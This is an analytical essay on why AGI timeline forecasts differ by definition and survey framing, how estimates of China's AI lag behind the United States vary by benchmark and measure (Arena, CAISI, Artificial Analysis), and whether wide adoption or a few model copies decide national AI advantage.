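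Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possibility is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date. The other group did not do this exercise. The survey also told that group, but not the full-automation group, to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain a gap of seven decades only if people expected a great deal of disruption.

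Another well-established framing effect in this survey cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave its probability within a fixed number of years. The second method produces later forecasts, and for high-level machine intelligence it doubled the wait from 17 years to 34. But the raw answers in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show the gap with both methods. The median answers from respondents asked for years were 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% within 40 years for tasks and 10% within 50 years for occupations.

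Grace and colleagues' other results count against one possibility they mention, which is that respondents thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. When naming jobs that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work, then science. They also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years.

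Or respondents may have ignored the instruction and forecast adoption. A hospital with no doctors is much harder to imagine than a machine that can do every task in a hospital. Mowshowitz suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job. If so, 2116 is partly a forecast about law and custom. Adamczewski found that forecasts of full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. Two different readings of the question could explain this split, but so could a real disagreement about the technology. The survey's preprint mentions the adoption reading, but the journal version that Grace and colleagues published in October 2025 omits it. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how they read the question.

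Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions into one estimate, a 50% chance by 2073, partly to stop people from picking whichever date they prefer. He found that the earlier date had received far more publicity. Averaging is reasonable if both groups were forecasting the same event. If some respondents were forecasting what machines will be able to do and others how employers will use them, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

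AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises the survey as predicting AGI by 2047 or 2116, "depending on the definition". This overstates how much the definitions explain the gap, since they hardly differ as written.

The dates are now old. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, but it is a separate project with different questions, so it cannot show whether the gap has closed.

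### The superhuman coder

AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, uses a milestone with much more precise terms. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers
- on average, each agent completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer
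- running them all would take 5% of the company's computing budget.

The agents have to write and run experiments, but they do not have to come up with the ideas or decide which experiments matter most.

For a lab with 100 engineers, this means 3,000 agents. Since each works 30 times as fast as the best engineer, they would do as much coding as 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 copies of that engineer. In one hour they would do 90,000 hours of work, or about 45 years at 2,000 hours a year. The lab would still have 95% of its computing power for everything else, including running the experiments the agents had written.

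The definition requires only that the lab "could run" the agents, so the lab does not have to use them. But it does need enough chips, so the same model can be a superhuman coder at one lab and not at another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip can run one agent at the required speed. A lab with 100 engineers needs 3,000 agents. If it has 100,000 chips, it can run 5,000 agents on 5% of them, which is more than enough. A lab with just as many engineers but only 10,000 chips can run 500. If the first lab grew to 200 engineers, it would need 6,000 agents, and its model would no longer qualify.

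Lifland and Jurkovic each estimate how much requiring speed and large numbers of agents adds. They start from an AI that can do the company's real coding projects at the same cost and speed as people. Lifland's median estimate for getting from there to thousands of much faster agents is 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. Jurkovic's median is 6 months. So two people who agree about what every model can do, but disagree about whether "automated coding" requires speed and numbers, could date it half a year apart, or several years apart if progress on cost is slow.

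The later model from AI Futures Project, released in December 2025, instead uses an "Automated Coder", a system that can fully automate a company's coding and so replace its coding staff. The new milestone drops the requirement for 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed, which makes it easier to reach and closer to a plain definition by ability. Because the milestones differ, anyone comparing the group's older and newer forecasts needs to check which milestone each date refers to.

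### One expensive model

Suppose a lab builds a model that can do every office job slightly better than the typical worker but cannot do physical work. The worker costs $80,000 a year, and the model costs $200,000 to do the same work.

| Definition | Does the model meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Yes | It beats the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and cost does not matter |
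| Levels of AGI, Exceptional | No | It is only slightly better than the median |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | "Outperform" may or may not include price, and office work may or may not be "most" work |
| $100 billion in profit | Probably not | Few employers would pay more for the model than for a worker |
| High-level machine intelligence (2023) | No | It costs more than people and cannot do physical tasks |
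| Full automation of labor (2023) | No | The same, unless someone could already build cheaper machines that also do physical jobs |
| Superhuman coder | No | It would take far too much computing |

The model misses the requirement in the last row by a huge margin. Suppose the best engineer costs $500,000 a year and the model again costs two and a half times as much for the same work. Doing the work of 90,000 such engineers would cost $112.5 billion a year, which would be 5% of the lab's computing budget only if that budget were $2.25 trillion. The Automated Coder is much less demanding. Replacing 100 of these engineers would cost $125 million instead of $50 million, which a rich lab might gladly pay. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would also allow the extra cost, since it permits a factor of five.

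Surveys have not always included price. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey in which respondents predicted when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That wording leaves out cost, so the expensive model would pass on every office task and miss the milestone only because the list includes physical tasks. The survey also used the older "better and more cheaply" wording, under which the model would fail on every task.

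Now suppose a second lab builds an equally good model six months later and cuts the cost to $50,000. By the standard of Morris and colleagues, the first lab won the race to Competent AGI, and the second only made it cheaper. If the 2023 survey's definition covered only office work, the second lab would have won, because the first lab's model never met that definition. Either lab could cite OpenAI's charter to claim that it won.

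## Measuring whether one country's models have passed another's

Some estimates published in 2026 put China's AI models less than 3% behind American ones, while others put them up to nine months behind. The percentages are score gaps, or differences between two models' results on the same test at the same date. The months are time lags, or how long ago the leader's models performed as well as the follower's best model does now. The estimates also use different tests, dates and groups of models, which explains most of the disagreement.

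| Estimate | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | March | the top model from each country | users' votes on Arena |
| about 8 months | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | CAISI's tests |
| 3 to 6 months | spring | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | an estimate attributed to DeepSeek |
| about 3% | October | top Chinese and American models | a Bloomberg Intelligence series |
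| 6 to 7 months | October | open-weight and closed models | hacking tests |
| up to 9 months | November | future Chinese models and their competitors | a forecast |
| about 3 months | December | the best open-weight model and released closed models | a combined index of tests |

### Where the figures come from

The 2.7% comes from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the scores behind it. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt.

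Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores matters. Ignoring ties, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the scores is meaningless, because the result depends on where Arena set its scale. Both models scored around 1,450, which makes 39 points about 2.7%. If Arena had set the whole scale 1,000 points lower, the same lead would have been nearly 9%, but the predicted 56% would not have changed.

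The "around 3 percent" in China Daily came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. It had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On its measure, the gap therefore shrank by two-thirds between May and the autumn, a change that readers would miss if they compared only Stanford's March figure of 2.7% with the later 3%. ChinaTechNews mentions rankings on LiveBench, a collection of automatically marked tests, but does not explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the percentage.

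The eight-month lag comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. The estimate of three to six months is for the same model at about the same time, so the two estimates conflict.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The comparison is not by country, but the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch had found a lag of four months in general capability in May, and about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The AISI and Epoch figures for hacking are close enough that they may be consistent.

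The largest figure is a forecast. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". That could be true even if they are three months behind today.

### Score gaps and time lags

The three-month figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

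The lag had been 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's parameters. It grew to 93 days over the next 29 days, although neither model changed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) misreads the 93 days as the time Moonshot took to reach Fable 5.1's level. Moonshot took at most 64 days, and arguably fewer. Willison was already using the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. Since Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 only as a service, 52 days seems the fairer figure.

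A score gap, by contrast, stays the same until somebody releases a better model, and then it can jump. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes. American labs had released better models in between, but some of the wider gap may be due to changes in the index, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions.

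Because models arrive one at a time, a tiny difference in score can change a follower's measured lag by months. Suppose a leader releases models scoring 100 in January, 120 in July and 140 the following January. Two months after that last release, a follower with a score of 119 is eight months behind, since the leader passed that level in July. A follower with a score of 121 is only two months behind, since the leader didn't pass that level until the second January.

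The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in scores, depending on how fast the leader is improving. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models lagged by four months on average between January and May 2026, which Epoch AI (2026) equates to 8 points. If the leader improved twice as fast and the followers stayed four months behind, the score gap would grow to about 16 points. Reports could then disagree about whether the gap had grown, depending on whether they measured it in points or in months.

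Even which country is ahead depends on which models are compared. The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 points on the index that Raschka used. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher. So for anyone who needed to run a model on their own computers, China had passed the United States.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

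p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, because σ(0) = ½. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. CAISI collected results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. It then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds.

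CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI gave the fields equal weight and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. The weights below apply that rule to these nine benchmarks alone. The full calculation also included older benchmarks, so the true weights would differ somewhat.

| Field | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
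| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
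| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| | Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

Two of these tests are not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a set of its puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen. Keeping tasks private makes it less likely that they were in a model's training data. V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate from a sample of the tasks, which is a little worrying for such an important number.

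One can convert V4 Pro's score into a lag in months by finding an American model that performed about as well. GPT-5 did, and it had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI also plots each country's best models by release date and draws a trend line through them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which explains the procedure more fully, counts a model towards its country's line only if it beat every earlier model from that country. The time lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which in May was also roughly eight months.

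If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in about eight months, or roughly 58 points a month. At half that pace, the same score gap would have meant a lag of 16 months.

By July, CAISI was reporting that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That is a lag of about six months, compared with about eight for V4 Pro. But CAISI had also stopped testing abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done badly, so some of the apparent narrowing of the gap may come from the change of tests.

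### Why easy tests show small gaps

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high. This ratio is the same for every task because the task's difficulty, δ, cancels out in the comparison. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, according to CAISI, so the ratio is between about 10 and 16 if the errors are independent. CAISI's July report also gives the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the ratio about 14.

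If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 4/12.5 = 0.32 to 1, a 24% chance of success. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1 and V4 Pro's are about 7.9 to 1, an 89% chance.

| GPT-5.5's success rate | V4 Pro's success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 1 |
| 99% | 89% | 10 |
| 80% | 24% | 56 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
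| 10% | 0.9% | 9 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the two models would score almost the same on a test of tasks like those in the first row. A test that is far too hard for both models also hides most of the difference.

In CAISI's table, no benchmark on which both models missed some tasks has an odds ratio close to 12.5. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%, which gives an odds ratio of 4.5. One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If GPT-5.5 solved three tasks 99%, 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds ratio were 12.5 on each, GPT-5.5 would average 66% and V4 Pro 38%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages is about 3.

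The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the choice of test. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by half a percentage point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (89.3% to 89.8%), but by more than 33 points on the hacking benchmark Cybench (40% to 73.5%).

GPT-5's odds of success were only 1.05 times Kimi's on MMLU-Pro but 4.2 times Kimi's on Cybench, a contrast that high scores alone cannot explain. Kimi, the Chinese model, was probably much closer to GPT-5 in general knowledge than in hacking. CAISI's formula cannot represent this, because it gives each model a single ability that applies to every subject. When models have different strengths, the overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. V4 Pro was at most three points behind GPT-5.5 on each mathematics test but 39 points behind in hacking, so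 someone who cared only about mathematics would find CAISI's estimate that China is eight months behind far too pessimistic.

### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek did not have to misreport anything to get this result. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

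The difference came from which tests each organisation used. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and slightly ahead on the three mathematics tests. But DeepSeek's report did not include PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive-Diamond, and V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind on those. These three benchmarks make up half the weight in CAISI's nine-benchmark total.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

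Companies picking flattering tests probably doesn't fully explain why estimates of the lag differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which no Chinese lab controls, and finds lags of 2.2 months for V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. CAISI estimates about eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones.

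Developers of open-weight models may train more heavily for the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. Private tests may also cover different skills, or may be newer and harder, so fewer models score near the maximum. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

The fall in China's estimated lag from eight months in May to three in December is weak evidence that China caught up by five months. Most of the drop could come from switching from CAISI's tests to Artificial Analysis' index, where V4 Pro's lag was already short in the spring.

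### Objections to CAISI's private tests

The drawback of a private test is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. ollin, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, took the results to mean that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks and that the model was less capable on unfamiliar tasks. But ollin also offered a less charitable reading, in which the US government had found American models to be best on tests that only it could run. An evaluator can bias the results by overlooking bugs that affect some models more than others, and ollin would not have been surprised if Chinese evaluators had reached the opposite conclusion.

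CAISI's reports partly address the concern that its tests might be unfair to Chinese models. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and gave all the models the same harness and token budgets. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score, which helped rule out a faulty setup. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's scores by 5–10%, which a tester trying to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to do.

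These are good answers to the charge of picking tests after the fact. But outsiders still cannot check whether the PortBench tasks are sound, and a shared harness may suit some models better than others, as it seems to have done on SWE Atlas.

Someone who distrusts CAISI could discard PortBench, its private test, and still find V4 Pro well behind GPT-5.5. V4 Pro was 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond. ollin counted that test as private too, but CAISI describes it as public, and its 285 puzzles come from a platform run by Arizona State University. On ARC-AGI-2, which the government did not create, V4 Pro was 33 points behind, almost the same as the 34 points on PortBench. Whether the lag would still be eight months without PortBench is less clear, because that also depends on the weights.

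### Counting cost

DeepSeek's V4 Pro may cost less than American models of similar ability. CAISI looked for American models that were not much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models trailed American models on both cost and performance.

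CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. They also exclude PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. A company whose work resembles those tests might pay for many more failed attempts with V4 Pro than with a better American model.

Chinese models are not always cheaper than their American rivals. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

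### Counting unreleased models

Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag between the labs longer or shorter than the lag between their public models. CAISI's May comparison covered only released models, but its July report also gives results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

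On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GPT-5.5, the best of the generally available models that CAISI listed, scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top model. It makes little difference on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5.

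Chinese labs may also have capabilities that they don't release. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A test of the public model could therefore underestimate what Moonshot knows how to build. A comparison that includes unreleased American models should include unreleased Chinese ones too.

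### Training on a rival's outputs

The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", ABC News reported. Distillation means training a model on answers generated by a more capable model. A model that is three months behind is that far behind whether or not its developer used distillation. But distillation raises doubt about whether Chinese labs could take the lead, because a developer that relies on a more capable model's answers may not be able to surpass that model.

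tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate capabilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it derives from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down to work on safety. A lag in months cannot answer that, because a follower that depends on the leader's models would slow down too, while one that does not would catch up.

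There is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, since it lets Chinese developers draw on the abilities of models trained on other people's chips.

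The commentator 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes the earlier Kimi K3's gains to its own innovations in model design. These points count against the view that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation. They are weaker evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, and no defence is likely to stop every attempt.

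Access to chips could matter as much. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses that access altogether.

The time between releases could alone produce alarming headlines about a growing lag. Suppose that each new model from a Chinese lab matches what the leader had two months earlier. If the lab releases a model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release brings it back down. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag reaches 14 months. Other Chinese labs would probably release something in the meantime, so the national lag would not grow that much. But a reader who sees the figure rise should check whether Chinese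 models are further behind at release than before, or whether it has just been a long time since the last one.

### Three headlines as complete claims

**"China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI."** Based on Arena scores in March 2026, users comparing answers from the top-scoring American model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the top-scoring Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, would have preferred Claude's about 56% of the time. This estimate ignores ties and price.

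**"DeepSeek V4 lags behind the frontier by about 8 months."** In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its overall success rate, adjusted for difficulty, was about the same as that of a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI tested hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted them equally. It used the same harness and token budgets for every model and did not include cost in the score.

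**"Chinese models are three months behind."** On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. A publicly available American model had first matched or exceeded that score 93 days earlier. The comparison leaves out cost and unreleased models.

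## When wide use decides a race and when a few copies are enough

A country whose best model is three months behind its rival's could still gain more from AI if its factories, hospitals and offices make more use of the models they have. But a small team with a few copies of a very good model might be able to break into a power company's network without any help from the wider economy. Which country is ahead therefore depends on whether the effect being compared comes from wide use or from a few copies.

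### Jeffrey Ding's case for adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that debates about national technological power pay too much attention to who invents things first. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) describes his alternative of giving more weight to "diffusion capacity", a country's ability to spread inventions through its economy.

The argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving for decades and come to be used in most industries. Their benefits come slowly because firms have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

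In outline, the argument runs:

1. In the long run, a great power's strength depends on how fast its productivity grows.
2. Most of that growth comes from general-purpose technologies spreading across many industries, and much less from profits in the industry that invented them.
3. Some countries spread these technologies better than others, for example because they train more ordinary engineers.
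4. So a country that is good at spreading them can overtake the country that invented them.

Ding's historical cases include the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was stronger in science during this period. By 1914 Germans had won 14 Nobel prizes in the sciences and Americans had won two or three, depending on whether a French surgeon working in New York counts as American. German firms also made most of the world's synthetic dyes, which were high technology at the time. Yet the average American manufacturing worker produced about twice as much as a British one and considerably more than a German one.

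Ding credits machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts. American firms took these methods from gunmaking into sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers, and industry agreed on standard sizes for things like screws, all without needing the world's best scientists.

The case fits the theory well, but it fits other theories too. The United States also had cheap land, plenty of coal, a huge domestic market and a shortage of workers that gave employers a good reason to buy machines. Politics may matter as well. Daniel Drezner titled his contribution to the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions".

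A country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at inventing than at spreading inventions. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that most assessments of China's rise focus overwhelmingly on its capacity to invent. If China has a diffusion deficit, these assessments overrate its prospects for growth. A ChinaTalk interview covers why Ding thinks China has one and discusses lessons from the Soviet Union, which put a satellite in orbit but struggled to modernise its ordinary factories.

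Ding's theory is about economic growth. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) said that it is less relevant to the other ways states turn science into influence, and that a focus on invention may be right for some of them, such as prestige. The theory is therefore little help in predicting who would win a contest between hackers.

### Horowitz on armed forces

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, applied a related idea to war in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, who takes up a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation has to change its training, career paths and idea of its purpose.

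If money is the main obstacle to adopting a military innovation, rich states adopt it first. If the organisation has to change a great deal, young forces may adopt it before old and successful ones. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but the Japanese and American navies went further in building their fleets around carriers. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet many younger groups took it up while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

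An effect that needs only a few copies of a technology can still need a lot of cooperation. A navy needs only a handful of aircraft carriers, for example, but thousands of pilots, mechanics and officers have to learn to work together before the ships are much use.

### Does China lead in deployment?

If Ding is right, the country to watch is the one that uses AI most widely, which many commentators say is China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that while American companies pursue AGI, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Its examples include phones that can order food by themselves, driverless taxis and humanoid robots.

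The Chinese government's AI Plus programme supports the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education, health care and other fields. A related initiative focuses on manufacturing, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other machines with AI in them a target industry. When China's State Council launched AI Plus nationally in August 2025, it called for smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It is hard to know what meeting those targets would mean, because a phone might count even if its owner never opens the built-in assistant.

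A target also doesn't show what people do now. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects surveys meant to measure this, and their results conflict.

| Measure | Date | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes survey | July 2024 | 83% | 65% | organisations "using GenAI" |
| McKinsey survey | March 2025 | 56% | 57% | respondents who use AI, in "Greater China" and "North America" |
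| Microsoft estimate | November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | share of the working-age population using AI |
| Headcount implied by Microsoft's estimate | November 2025 | 150.4 million | 57.9 million | working-age people using AI |
| Factory robots | 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | robots in operation, with or without AI |

China's lead is clearest in the first survey, but an organisation can count as "using" AI if one department has tried a chatbot. In the same survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, so China's lead may come from firms that had started using it but not fully implemented it.

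CSIS says that in McKinsey's survey, 25% of people in Greater China regularly used AI for work, compared with 15% in North America, while 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America used it both for work and personally. The 25% and 15% are presumably people who use AI only for work, since the figures add up exactly to the totals in the table (25 + 31 = 56 and 15 + 42 = 57). On that reading, the two regions were nearly level in the share of people who use AI for work at all.

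Microsoft estimates that a much larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, but that China has 2.6 times as many users. The share is the better measure for Ding's purposes because productivity is output per worker. A company that wants customers or data would care more about the number of users. Microsoft's figure for China is probably less reliable than its American one, because it works from its own usage data, adjusted for market share, and sees less of what people do on Chinese apps than on American ones.

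The sources' different dates may also explain some of the disagreement. Adoption was rising fast in both countries, so China could have led in mid-2024 and trailed by late 2025. All three sources are about a year old or older and predate the models people use today.

China has a large lead in robots, but many factory robots repeat one fixed movement and use no AI. China also has several times as many factory workers as the United States, so any lead per worker is much smaller. The United States leads in cloud computing, through which many firms get access to AI. CSIS describes China's cloud adoption as relatively low, which gives some support to Ding's argument that China has a diffusion deficit.

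Brookings relies partly on downloads. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Download totals don't measure how much people in China use AI, because the downloads come from all over the world. They also leave out closed models, which nobody can download and which include most of the best American ones. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. That is a success for Alibaba, but on Ding's theory the gain in productivity goes mostly to the United States.

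The general claim that China leads in deployment is therefore unproven. China leads in factory robots and open-weight downloads, and it may lead in consumer devices that can act for their owners. In the most recent of these estimates, a larger share of people used AI in the United States than in China. None of the measures shows how much more anyone produced as a result, which is what the theory is about.

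### The argument that a few copies suffice

People who worry most about the leading labs often think that adoption figures are beside the point. Their argument has four premises:

1. A small number of copies can produce some of AI's most important effects.
2. Speeding up AI research is one of these effects, and AI can already do it or soon will.
3. Faster research leads to better AI, which makes research faster still, so an early lead grows.
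4. Rivals cannot copy or counter the leader's advances before the lead becomes decisive.

If all four are true, the country with the leading lab could win even if its factories were slow to adopt AI.

A flaw in a widely used program exists on every computer that runs it, so one copy of a model that finds the flaw can put millions of machines at risk. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software flaws had jumped after Claude Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. We would expect such a jump if a few users were enough to find flaws at scale, though the timing does not prove that the model caused it.

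The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly. Even so, they accept in a May essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

Defence is different, because a repair protects only the computers it is installed on. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of machines two months after Microsoft had released a fix. A few copies of a model may be enough to find a flaw and write the repair, but protecting a country still requires installing that repair widely.

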